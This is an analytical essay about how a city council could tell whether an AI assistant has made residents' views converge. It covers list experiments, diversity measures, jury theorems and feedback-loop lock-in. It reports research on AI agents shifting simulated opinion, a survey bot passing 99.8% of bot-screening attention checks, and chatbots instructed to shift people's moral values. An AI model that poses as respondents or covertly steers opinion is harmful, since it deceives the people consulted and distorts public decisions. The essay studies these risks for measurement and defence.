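Much of this is prediction, and Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional. But they regard AI-supported election interference as documented, citing deepfakes and fabricated news outlets in several countries' 2024 campaigns. They also acknowledge that malicious coordination is hard to distinguish from bursts of real grassroots activity, and that people could use false accusations of being a bot as a weapon.

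Older signs of coordination still expose many accounts. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) identified 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts on X between May 2024 and March 2026 by looking for identical or nearly identical text. AI agents may also leave familiar traces. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network with 10 campaign agents and 40 ordinary users, all run by language models. Just telling the campaign agents who their allies were made them coordinate almost as strongly as letting them discuss and vote on a strategy. They reposted the same material and their messages converged, much as in campaigns run by people. A simulation of 50 accounts is very different from a real platform, but the result gives some reason to doubt that the usual methods will stop working altogether.

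### Whether fake voices move real opinions

If fake participants only inflate a count, the council can remove them and count again. The damage is harder to undo if they have changed what residents believe.

In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) had 200 simulated users, based on the histories of real Reddit users, discuss a topic for 50 rounds. In other runs, they added 80 agents that always argued against the initial majority. The share of simulated users who ended up opposed to capitalism was 2% without the added agents and 35.2% with them. With the agents, opposition to the majority view on abortion also rose from 7.5% to 20%, and support for Brexit rose from 8% to 29.5%. Opposition to feminism rose only from zero to 0.5%.

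He and colleagues attribute the differences to how firm each consensus was, and call the consensus on capitalism weak. That explanation is doubtful, because in the runs without added agents capitalism ended with the largest majority of the four topics, at 89.4%. A more basic limit is that every participant was a language model. The experiment shows that such models shift when enough other models disagree with them, but people might be more stubborn or leave the discussion.

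*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment in which 127 people each discussed one factual claim and one question of values in a group chat with three AI agents. For some participants, all three agents disagreed throughout. For others, one agent disagreed while two were supportive, and for the rest, the supportive agents switched sides one after the other. On factual claims, unanimous disagreement moved opinions fastest and furthest, by 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations more than the gradual switch did. On values, the shifts were smaller and less consistent. Some participants felt that the agents were ganging up on them and became surer of their original view.

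This is mildly reassuring for the city, because putting safety before privacy is a value. But how residents apply that value depends partly on what they believe about crime. Three voices agreeing that burglary has doubled could change someone's mind about cameras without mentioning privacy.

Evidence from real campaigns is mixed. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Di Marco and colleagues found that coordinated accounts had little influence on how posts spread in the 2019 British election, but that in some state-backed campaigns they were as well placed to spread material as the most central accounts in the network. They measured how far messages spread, not whether the messages changed anyone's values. Finding fake accounts in the consultation would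 therefore not establish that they had changed residents' views.

### Survey answers written by AI

The council might try to avoid fake accounts by commissioning an online survey. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that AI can complete surveys too. He built a program that took on a persona with a specific age, education and income, and answered to match. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks that researchers use to screen out bots and careless respondents. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have been enough to reverse the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election.

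Those numbers are small because the polls were close. If a poll of 1,000 people splits 505 to 495, eleven extra responses for the trailing side reverse it. Raising a result by 30 points takes far more, so survey bots are a greater danger to the council when opinion is evenly divided.

Real respondents may also submit answers that aren't their own. Someone paid a small sum per survey may have an AI assistant answer the questions to save time, without meaning to deceive anyone. If many people do this with the same assistant, its lean will show up in the results as public opinion. Sampling residents from the address register and interviewing them in person would prevent most of this, which is one argument for a standing panel of verified residents.

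### Why people conceal dissent

Verified residents can still misreport their views. The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that people weigh what they want, the harm an honest answer would do to their reputation, and the discomfort of pretending. A tenant in the city may oppose cameras but praise them in front of a landlord who supports them.

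Kuran used the idea to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. Suppose ten residents oppose the cameras, and each will say so once enough of the others have. One speaks regardless, and the rest wait until 20%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100% of the group have spoken. Only the first resident speaks, because 10% is not enough for anyone else. Now suppose that one of the two residents waiting for 20% becomes slightly braver and needs only 10%. She speaks, which brings the total to 20%, so the next resident speaks too, and so on until nine of the ten openly oppose the cameras. Hardly anyone's private opinion has changed, but a poll would have recorded a collapse in support.

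He also thought concealment eventually changes what people believe. If nobody argues for privacy in public, newcomers and children never hear the argument, and in time they sincerely favour safety. The council would then find real agreement that still did badly on the condition of live alternatives.

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately reject a view but wrongly think that most of the others accept it. In 1993, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found it among Princeton students, who were less comfortable with campus drinking than they believed the average student was. Pluralistic ignorance often accompanies preference falsification, but the two can occur separately. For example, residents might all know that their neighbours are only pretending to agree, and keep pretending themselves because the council punishes dissent.

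The spiral of silence, a theory the German researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann published in English in 1974, describes how such a misjudgement could grow. It holds that people fear isolation and constantly gauge which opinions are gaining ground. Those who think their side is losing say less, which makes it look weaker and silences more of its supporters. Later research supports only a modest version of this theory. A 2018 review by Jörg Matthes, Johannes Knoll and Christian von Sikorski combined 66 studies and found a correlation of about 0.1 between how much support people thought their opinion had and how willing they were to express it.

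Even if the effect is modest, fake neighbours could lead residents to hide their dissent without persuading anyone that cameras are good. If privacy-minded residents come to believe they are alone, some will stop speaking up, and the apparent majority may outlast the fake accounts.

### A list experiment in the city

A list experiment lets people register a view without telling the interviewer that they hold it. The council recruits 2,000 verified residents and divides them at random into two groups of 1,000. One group reads four ordinary statements, such as "the library should open on Sundays" and "buses should run after midnight". The other reads the same four plus "safety should come before privacy". Everyone reports how many statements they accept, but not which ones.

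Suppose residents accept an average of 1.90 statements on the short list and 2.45 on the long list. Because the lists were assigned at random, the two groups should accept the ordinary statements equally often. The difference of 0.55 must then come from the added statement, so about 55% of residents privately agree with it, compared with 85% who agree in public.

Disguising individual answers makes the estimate less precise. If the answers in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 0.045. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 9 points, so private support probably lies between 46% and 64%. A direct question to 1,000 people would have a margin of only about 2 points at 85%. The 30-point gap is still too large to be sampling error. But the council can't conclude that nobody has changed their mind since the assistant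 arrived, because support could have risen or fallen by up to 9 points. Halving the margin would take four times as many people.

The council should also ask a third random group of verified residents directly whether they accept the safety statement. The wording will then match, and the comparison can help separate fabricated agreement from concealed dissent.

| Online consultation | Direct question to verified residents | List experiment | Most likely explanation |
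|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 85% | Residents hold the view |
| 85% | 85% | 55% | Residents conceal dissent |
| 85% | 55% | 55% | The consultation attracted fake or unrepresentative participants |

### Where list experiments go wrong

Besides relying on random assignment, the method assumes that people count the safety statement truthfully and that its presence doesn't change how they judge the other statements. A resident who reads the safety statement just after one about police patrols, for example, might start thinking about crime and accept both. The council can partly check for this, because adding a statement should never reduce the share of people who accept at least two. A clear fall would mean that the longer list had changed their other answers.

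A count can also reveal someone's view, because a privacy supporter who rejects all four ordinary statements would have to answer "zero", which shows that she rejected safety too. If 40 of the 1,000 people with the long list avoid this by answering "one", the estimate will be four percentage points too high. The council can reduce the problem by including statements that almost everyone accepts. It should also keep the assistant out of the survey, because residents who think it records their answers have no reason to trust that the count hides their views.

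Careless answers can look like dissent. People who pick a number at random will average 2 on the four-statement list and 2.5 on the five-statement list, a difference that looks like 50% support. If 85% of attentive residents truly agree and one person in five picks at random, the estimate falls to 78%. For it to fall to 55%, about six people in seven would have to pick at random.

Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach, Kyle Marquardt and Ora John Reuter ran into a related difficulty in *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017). Their list experiments in Russia in early 2015 put support for Putin at about 80%, within 10 points of what people said when asked directly. They also tried the method on uncontroversial subjects and found signs that it slightly lowers estimates, so the method itself may have produced some of that small gap. In 2020, Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor reviewed many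 list experiments and concluded that the gap between public and private answers is typically under 10 points. A gap of that size would be easy to miss in the city with a 9-point margin. If the council found a 30-point gap, that would be unusual enough that it should repeat the experiment before relying on the result.

### What people think their neighbours believe

A list experiment measures how many people conceal their view but shows little about why. The council can learn more by asking residents to guess what share of the city puts safety first. If they guess 85% when the private figure is 55%, they have taken their neighbours' public statements as sincere. If they guess about 55%, they already know that many people are pretending, so those who conceal their view have another reason, perhaps fear of a landlord or an official.

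Guesses about other people's views are also useful because people may report a friend's opinion more freely than their own. Mirta Galesic and colleagues found in 2018 that asking voters about their social circles improved predictions of the 2016 US and 2017 French presidential elections. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so the council should compare the guesses of safety and privacy supporters separately. Many residents of this city know their neighbours' views mainly through the assistant's summaries, so a wrong guess may reflect what the assistant has told them.

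Publishing how many people privately hold a view can change behaviour. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found in a 2020 study that most young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men did. When the researchers told some of them the true figure, those men became more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. The city could publish its 55% figure and then ask the direct question again. If public support for safety falls well below 85%, many residents had probably kept quiet because they thought few others agreed with them. If it stays at 85%, either residents had another reason to keep quiet or the list experiment was wrong.

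## Measuring whether people's views have become more alike

Suppose the list experiment also gives 85%, so the council knows that its residents are real and mean what they say. It still has to work out how much more alike their views have become, and in what respect.

### Wording, ideas, opinions and values

Wording is how people express a point, and ideas are the points themselves. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) lists claims, themes and examples among the forms ideas take in an essay. Stated opinions are the positions people report on a particular question, such as whether to install cameras. Values, such as putting safety before privacy, last longer than opinions and guide people's answers to many such questions.

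Any of these can converge without the others. Two residents who ask the assistant to polish their letters may end up using the same phrases to argue for opposite conclusions. Two others may both want cameras, one because she fears burglars and the other because he wants to catch dangerous drivers, so they share an opinion but not the idea behind it. Another resident may drop her objection to cameras because the price has halved, without changing her values.

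Large studies of writing have found that texts can become more alike in style while their meaning barely changes. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three language models polish texts that people wrote before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The variance in the texts' complexity fell by 21–50%, depending on the texts and the model, but 87% of the rewrites scored above 0.95 out of 1 for similarity of meaning to the original.

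In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared college admissions essays by 372,793 applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words but expressed less varied ideas, and three controlled experiments indicated that AI use can produce this pattern. Raters still judged the later essays more creative, because the richer vocabulary impressed them. A councillor reading residents' letters could be misled in the same way.

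How much AI help changes a writer's ideas seems to depend on what the writer asks for. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an essay in which light AI editing left the argument unchanged. When the AI did more to structure the essay, it added its own thesis, counterarguments and rebuttals.

### Counting positions

Ecologists measure the variety of species in a habitat with a family of measures called Hill numbers, which work equally well for opinions. If a share *p*ᵢ of the population holds position *i*, the Hill number of order *q* is (Σ *p*ᵢ^*q*)^(1/(1−*q*)). This is the effective number of positions, so a result of 3 means that the population is as diverse as one split equally among three positions. The order *q* sets how much common positions count compared with rare ones.

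- At order 0, every position counts equally, however few people hold it, so the result is simply the number of positions.
- At order 1, the formula has no direct value, but as *q* approaches 1 it approaches e^*H*. Here *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ is the Shannon entropy, which expresses how uncertain we are about the position of a resident picked at random.
- At order 2, the result is 1/Σ *p*ᵢ². The sum Σ *p*ᵢ² is the chance that two residents picked at random agree, so common positions dominate.

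When the city was split 55/45, its entropy was 0.688 and its effective number was e^0.688, or 1.99. At 85/15, the entropy was 0.423 and the effective number was 1.53. At order 2, the effective number fell from 1/(0.55² + 0.45²), or 1.98, to 1/(0.85² + 0.15²), or 1.34.

The same change in opinion can look modest or dramatic, depending on the measure. The effective number of positions falls by 23% at order 1 and 32% at order 2, entropy falls by 39%, and variance, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for a yes-or-no question, falls by 48%. The council should choose its measure before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick the one that suits its case.

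A study should also report diversity at more than one order, because average diversity can hold steady while minority positions vanish. Suppose a more detailed survey finds that 70% of residents want cameras throughout the city and 20% want none. The other 10% divide equally among five compromises, such as cameras only outside schools or deleting all footage after a day. Two years later, all five compromises have disappeared, and residents split 63% for cameras and 37% against.

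| Effective number of positions | Safety first, 55/45 | Safety first, 85/15 | Cameras, with compromises | Cameras, 63/37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Order 1 | 1.99 | 1.53 | 2.62 | 1.93 |
| Order 2 | 1.98 | 1.34 | 1.88 | 1.87 |

At order 2, the measure barely reflects the loss of the compromises, because the two large camps have become more equal in size. At order 0, it reflects the loss fully but depends heavily on how many people the council surveys. A survey of 100 residents has a 13% chance of missing a position that 2% of them hold (0.98¹⁰⁰), so if the second survey is small, a compromise that some residents still hold could seem to have disappeared.

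Quite different populations can also have the same effective number. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* sorted 617 metaphors for time written by language models by what they compared time to, and calculated an effective number of 1.86. Of these metaphors, 85% compared time to a river, and the rest were scattered among many other images. Two camps of roughly similar size could also produce that effective number. Publishing the share of the largest position alongside it distinguishes the two cases.

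### Spread, distance and correlation

Hill numbers treat all positions as equally far apart, so they are poorly suited to opinions that come in degrees. Suppose residents rate their priorities from 0 (privacy always wins) to 10 (safety always wins). If they spread evenly over the eleven points, the variance is 10. If they then split into two equal groups at 0 and 10, the variance rises to 25, even though nine of the eleven positions are now empty. If those groups later move to 4 and 6, the variance drops to 1 while the effective number of positions stays at 2. The council therefore needs to measure both how far apart residents are, using variance, and how many positions they occupy, using Hill numbers.

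Letters and other free text don't sort views into positions that can be counted, so researchers usually measure the average distance between texts. A program converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related content get similar lists. The researchers then compare every pair of lists, often using a similarity scale where 1 means the two point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated.

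These similarity scores are easy to misread without a baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* found a median similarity of about 0.11 between AI answers to different prompts. For answers to the same prompt, the median was 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, and 20–32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8, the threshold earlier researchers had taken as a sign of convergence. The council should therefore compare residents' letters about cameras with letters on the same question written before the assistant arrived.

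To study values, the council has to look at several questions together. Suppose it asks about cameras, phone records and locker searches, and residents split 55/45 on each. If their answers to the three questions are independent, there are eight possible combinations, with an effective number of 1.99³, or 7.9. If everyone who favours safety on one question favours it on all three, there are only two combinations, with an effective number of 1.99. A shift from the first pattern to the second would make residents' overall outlooks far less varied without changing the percentages on any question.

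However, a high correlation between answers could mean either that residents absorbed a package of views from the assistant or that they thought about safety and privacy and applied their conclusion consistently. A low correlation can also occur when nearly everyone agrees. If 99% of residents favour safety on every question, the correlation may be close to zero because there are so few dissenters.

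### Groups that converge separately

A city can keep its overall diversity while the groups within it become more uniform. Suppose 500 residents use one assistant and 500 use another, and both groups start at 55% for safety. Two years later, 90% of one group and 20% of the other are for safety. The citywide figure is still 55%, and the effective number of positions at order 1 is still 1.99.

Ecologists separate the diversity within groups, called alpha, from the difference between groups, called beta. In the example, alpha falls from 1.99 to 1.51. Beta, the citywide effective number divided by alpha, rises from 1 to 1.32. It would reach 2 if the two groups had no position in common. Machine-learning researchers have established measures of variety within a set of texts but, *More Is Not More* (2026) points out, none for differences between sets, so the council would have to use the ecologists'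 method. It would also have to ask residents which assistant they use.

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes how assistants might drive groups apart. It draws on an experiment in which American Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose the assistant Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. If companies then refine each model on feedback from its own users, the models could diverge and attract audiences that differ even more.

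To test the feedback step, Törnberg and colleagues trained one of each pair of identical models on simulated feedback from a 90% Democratic audience and the other on simulated feedback from a 90% Republican audience. The two models in a pair then gave different answers to 12–41% of new questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the type of model. In a smaller test with a single type of model, the figure was 32% when each model learned from its own audience and 4% when both learned from the whole population. The 90% audiences were deliberately extreme, and the experiments measured changes in models, not in the people who use them.

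Even a single assistant could treat groups differently. Törnberg and colleagues trained models on feedback labelled with the user's party. One model gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to roughly a fifth of the questions, while another did so on only 3–4%. The council should therefore compare districts, age groups and political camps as well as the users of different assistants.

### The evidence on ideas and writing

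The broadest evidence that AI makes people's output more alike is *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), which combined 61 results from 19 studies comparing people working with generative AI to people working without it. Many of the studies measured similarity with text analysis software, while others had experts rate how varied the results were (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*).

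De Rooij and Biskjaer found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity, which publication bias did not explain. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference version, reports an effect of *d* = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a similarity score for AI-assisted work would exceed one for unassisted work about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

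The effect was stronger when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, than when they had a very open-ended task, such as listing uses for a paperclip. A consultation on how to reduce burglary is closer to the transport task, so its proposals may be fairly likely to converge. Some evidence also suggests that people's ideas stayed more alike after they stopped using AI, and that the effect occurs outside the laboratory. Both findings rest on few studies, and de Rooij and Biskjaer treat them as tentative.

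They suggest that an effect too subtle to notice in one case could matter once many people use similar systems. That is plausible, but an effect of a third of a standard deviation does not grow just because more people are affected. Something else would have to make it larger, such as people learning from each other's AI-assisted work.

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that language models favour the most common patterns in their training data, and that people who rely on the same models will converge in language, perspective and reasoning. Julia Grimmett describes the published version as an opinion paper in a University of Southern California notice, *AI may be making us think and write more alike*. The studies behind the argument support some parts of it much better than others.

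The evidence for homogenisation is strongest for ideas and creative writing. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, found that people using ChatGPT produced more ideas, in more detail, but different users' ideas were more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024) randomly assigned people to write short stories with no AI help, with the option of one AI-generated idea, or with the option of five. AI help made the stories more creative but more similar to each other.

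On perspective, the review cites an experiment by Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues in which Indian participants used AI suggestions to write about subjects such as food. Their essays became more like those of American participants and lost details of local customs. The review also cites a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, in which people used a writing assistant built to favour one side of an issue. Their survey answers afterwards were closer to that side. This is evidence about stated opinions, but the researchers had built in the bias, and they measured which way opinions moved, not whether they became less varied.

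### How little of it concerns values

The 61 results in the meta-analysis concern ideas, designs and creative work, such as short stories and transport proposals, not values. If the council cited them as evidence that its residents' values had converged, it would be assuming that findings about such work also apply to values.

A few studies come closer to measuring values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral judgements with a chatbot. The researchers followed up 47 of them and found that the effects on their judgements were still present after two weeks. The chatbot had been instructed to make people who judged strictly more lenient and people who judged leniently stricter, so it pushed both groups towards the middle. The experiment shows that a chatbot can shift moral judgements when instructed to, but it doesn't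 show whether ordinary use makes a population more uniform, because the researchers chose which way to push each person.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that people facing moral decisions went along with an AI recommendation about as often as with a human majority, as long as the AI gave reasons. If everyone received the same recommendation, their views could converge. But people can follow advice on one decision without adopting a new value, and the finding is about how often people conformed, not how varied their views were afterwards.

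Writing with AI may also influence what people believe. *Reactive Writers* (2026) analysed 1,291 sessions of writing with AI and interviewed 19 participants. People often began reading suggestions before they had worked out what they thought, then developed the ideas suggested to them. They did not notice the influence, and felt in full control because they could always edit the text. Shared wording could plausibly lead to shared opinions in this way, but whether it also leads to shared values is unknown. Sourati and colleagues note in their review that long-term studies of how reliance on AI affects thinking are still missing.

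### False signs of convergence

Diversity can appear to fall when the council surveys different people each time. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 residents use the assistant often and 70% of them put safety first, compared with 45% of the other 600, so citywide support is 55%. If the council draws its first sample from the address register and its second from the assistant's regular users, measured support will rise to 70% and the effective number of positions will fall from 1.99 to 1.84, although nobody has changed their mind. The admissions essays have a milder form of this problem, since different applicants wrote them each year. The council can avoid it by interviewing the same residents again, as long as it checks who dropped out.

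Choosing people for their extreme answers can also make views seem to converge more than they have. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, the most original essays fell from an average score of 2.86 to 2.05 after AI revision, while the least original rose from 1.00 to 1.72. Some of this is probably a real pull towards the middle, but when scores are imprecise, essays chosen for very high or low marks tend to score closer to the average the next time anyway. The same would happen if the council reinterviewed only its most committed privacy and safety supporters.

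The fall may also have begun before the assistant arrived. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues found that the variance of writing complexity in abstracts of computer science papers was already declining by 0.0008 a month on their measure before ChatGPT's release, and declined by 0.0022 a month afterwards. If the earlier trend had continued, it would have accounted for more than a third of the later decline.

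Letters from residents look more alike when the same AI assistant has polished them, even if the residents are as divided as ever. AI rewriting can also make it harder to infer values from word choice. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the study of 880,000 texts by Sourati and colleagues, AI rewriting made software six percentage points less accurate on average at identifying authors' personal characteristics. It weakened the link between friend-related words and valuing loyalty, but the link between religious words and valuing purity survived. An analyst might conclude that residents no longer differed much over loyalty when only their vocabulary had changed. Asking residents directly, or having some of them write without the assistant, would help to distinguish changes in values from changes in wording.

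The measuring tool may be an AI system. If the council uses a language model to sort letters into "safety" and "privacy", the model's mistakes will affect the measured diversity. Suppose the true split is still 55/45, but the model misreads one privacy letter in five as favouring safety. The measured split will be 64/36, and the effective number will drop from 1.99 to 1.92. Random mistakes, by contrast, make a lopsided city look more diverse than it is. If the true split is 85/15 and the model misreads one letter in ten from each side, the measured split will be 78/22.

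Unusual texts are particularly hard for a language model to classify. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, a language model sorted metaphors by their main idea. When the researchers changed the prompts to encourage originality, the share it could not classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, which made it hard to tell whether the number of ideas had increased. Minority views in the city might go uncounted in the same way. The council should use the same version of the model for both years' letters and have people classify a random sample without knowing which year each letter came from.

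Software that detects AI-written text can also create a spurious link between AI use and uniformity. If it misclassifies conventional human prose as AI-written, any drift towards conventional writing will both raise the apparent use of AI and lower the measured diversity. Collecting human writing for comparison has also become difficult. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* reports collecting a small set of answers from people online but discarding it as a baseline, on the suspicion that AI had written most of them.

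### Convergence through learning

A real fall in diversity may be an improvement. Suppose residents guess that the city has anywhere from 20 to 400 burglaries a year, and the council then publishes the correct figure of 120. Their guesses will cluster around 120, and the variance will fall sharply because people have learned something. Their opinions about cameras may then converge, and so may their priorities if some residents had put privacy first only because they thought burglary was rare. Törnberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models can help people find common ground and correct deeply held false beliefs.

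Whether a loss of variety matters depends on what people have lost. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that diversity means something only in a particular context, so the people concerned have to decide which differences count. That argument is about the output of language models, but it also applies to the city. The city loses nothing when wrong guesses about burglary disappear, but losing the five compromises on cameras matters because one of them might have been acceptable to both sides.

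Steering can also increase diversity. If only 20% of residents had put safety first, and the council had secretly used the assistant to raise that share to 50%, the effective number of positions would have risen from 1.65 to 2.

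## How many independent judgements stand behind an agreement

When 850 of 1,000 residents put safety first, the council may treat the size of the majority as evidence that they are right. It is good evidence only if the residents formed their views separately, just as 850 people reading the same thermometer give the city only one measurement of the temperature.

### Why separate judgement matters

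Condorcet proved in 1785 that large groups can be far more reliable than their members. Suppose residents are judging whether cameras would cut burglary, and each independently has a 55% chance of being right. A majority of 101 residents would be right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9% of the time.

Residents' judgements may not be independent even if the residents never speak to each other. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a secret ballot prevents one vote from influencing another, but voters may still share evidence, concepts or a hot room. These common causes usually make people right or wrong together. An assistant that gives every resident the same burglary figures is one such cause.

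Independence can also disappear when people sensibly learn from each other. Suppose a thousand residents announce one after another whether they think cameras work, and each has a private clue that is right two times in three. If the first two say yes, a third whose clue points to no will reason that two clues outweigh one, and will also say yes. Everyone after her faces the same calculation. The city settles on the wrong answer 20% of the time, because everyone follows whichever answer first gets two clues ahead. Economists call this an information cascade, and Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced cascades among laboratory volunteers in 1997.

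### The effective number of judgements

In 1965 the survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for how many independent observations would provide as much evidence as a set of correlated ones. For *n* people whose judgements have an average correlation of *r*, this effective number of independent judgements is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The formula comes from comparing how much two averages vary by chance. If each judgement has variance *v*, the average of *m* independent judgements has variance *v*/*m*. The average of *n* correlated judgements has variance (*v*/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), because their errors only partly cancel. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number.

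If the correlation *r* between residents' judgements is only 0.05, 1,000 residents provide the equivalent of 1,000/(1 + 999 × 0.05), or about 20, independent judgements. Doubling the population barely raises this number, because it can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 20 here. If each resident is right 55% of the time, a majority vote among all 1,000 is about as reliable as one among 20 independent residents, which is right only about two times in three.

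The council cannot infer *r* from the 85% figure, because a thousand people who each had an independent 85% chance of choosing safety would agree just as much. To judge dependence, it should look at whether people make the same mistakes, since people can independently notice the same truth. It could ask residents 40 factual questions about crime and cameras to which it knows the answers, and check whether they tend to get the same questions wrong. Hard questions also produce shared errors, so it would need to compare residents who use the assistant with residents who do not.

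### When there may be no fact to be right about

Condorcet's theorem assumes that one answer is correct. *Jury Theorems* calls this the central philosophical commitment of all such theorems, and notes that it is more controversial for values than for beliefs. There may be no fact about whether safety matters more than privacy. Even if there is one, nobody can check residents' answers against it, so the council cannot calculate the correlation between their errors about the value itself.

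It can do so for the beliefs that support the value, such as how common burglary is and how often officials misuse footage. For the rest, independence can mean separate scrutiny. A shopkeeper, a night nurse and a tenant whom the police once mistook for somebody else will test "safety first" against different experiences. If all three still hold it afterwards, the value has survived three tests, but it has survived none if they took it from the assistant without comparing it with anything in their own lives.

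The council can also ask whether people would hold different values if their source had favoured different ones. Suppose the 300 newcomers would all have stayed with privacy if the assistant had favoured it. Their change of mind then adds one judgement to the city's evidence. If they had each formed their earlier preference for privacy separately, the evidence is closer to 551 against 450 than to 850 against 150.

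A low effective number of independent judgements weakens the argument that so many people are unlikely to be wrong, but not the argument that a council should do what most people want. A resident who copied his view from the assistant will live under the cameras like everyone else, so the council should give his wishes the same weight.

### How a feedback loop could fix a false belief

If developers keep updating an assistant on its users' opinions, each update could make those users' judgements less independent. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop with a mathematical model of one AI system and *N* − 1 people who are all estimating an unknown quantity. In the city, that quantity might be the number of burglaries that cameras would prevent each year.

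1. In every round, each resident gets a new piece of private evidence, which is noisy but right on average.
2. Developers update the assistant on what residents believe. The update gives each resident's belief a weight of λ₁, where 1 would mean treating it as being as reliable as the assistant's own evidence.
3. Residents consult the assistant and combine its estimate with their own evidence, giving it a weight of λ₂. They treat it as an independent opinion, although it already contains their earlier beliefs.
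4. The next update treats the residents' new beliefs as fresh evidence, although these contain the assistant's previous answer.

This model adds confidence together, which is right when two independent sources agree, but here the same evidence is counted again. Each unit of confidence in the assistant's estimate passes λ₂ units to each of the *N* − 1 residents, and the next update collects λ₁ times that amount from each. A round trip therefore multiplies the confidence by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂.

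If that product is below 1, the echoes fade and the growing private evidence eventually outweighs them. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while private evidence grows only steadily, so errors in the first few rounds outweigh everything residents learn later. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has zero probability of settling on the truth. If it is exactly 1, the group still reaches the truth, but with too much confidence.

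With *N* = 101, there are 100 people and one assistant, so the product reaches 1 when both weights are 0.1. People can discount the assistant's view almost tenfold and still lock in a false belief. At weights of 0.11, each round trip multiplies confidence by 1.21, and 20 trips multiply it by about 45. At weights of 0.09, the multiplier is 0.81, and all the echoes of one piece of confidence add up to about five times the original. For the city's 1,000 residents, weights just above 0.032 would be enough to lock in a false belief.

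These low thresholds depend on the weight per person staying the same as the population grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not, since a poll of five million people can influence someone less than a talk with five friends. If the update averages residents' beliefs, λ₁ becomes 1/(*N* − 1) and the product is λ₂. Lock-in then requires residents to trust the assistant more than their own evidence, whatever the size of the city, which is possible but a much stronger condition.

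The residents in the model also never notice that their private evidence, which keeps approaching the truth, contradicts what they believe. Real people might count the burglaries on their street and stop trusting the assistant. Qiu and colleagues say that fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human opinion could prevent lock-in, but they leave open how strong these forces are. The theorem's conclusion that people are kept from the truth does not apply to values with no fact behind them. The loop could still make people surer of those values without giving them any new reason to hold them.

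Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 agents repeatedly consulting an authority that had access to the agents' beliefs. The agents and the authority all ran on the same small language model, and they discussed four contentious topics from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. They converged near one extreme on every topic. This shows what language models do when instructed to trust an authority. The team's analysis of real chatbot use raises separate questions about cause.

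Other assumptions lead to a less drastic result. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who average the opinions around them instead of adding up confidence, and who receive private evidence only once, at the start. They always reach a consensus, and the paper examines how far it lies from the average of everyone's original evidence. Some ways of weighting people's beliefs bring the consensus closer to that average across a wide range of communities if developers update the AI system slowly, but none does so reliably if they update it too fast. A feedback loop can therefore help or harm, so the council should find out how often the supplier retrains the assistant on residents' own words.

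### Whether several assistants restore independence

The obvious remedy is to consult more than one assistant, since asking the same one again achieves little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by one model were worth between one and two independent ratings.

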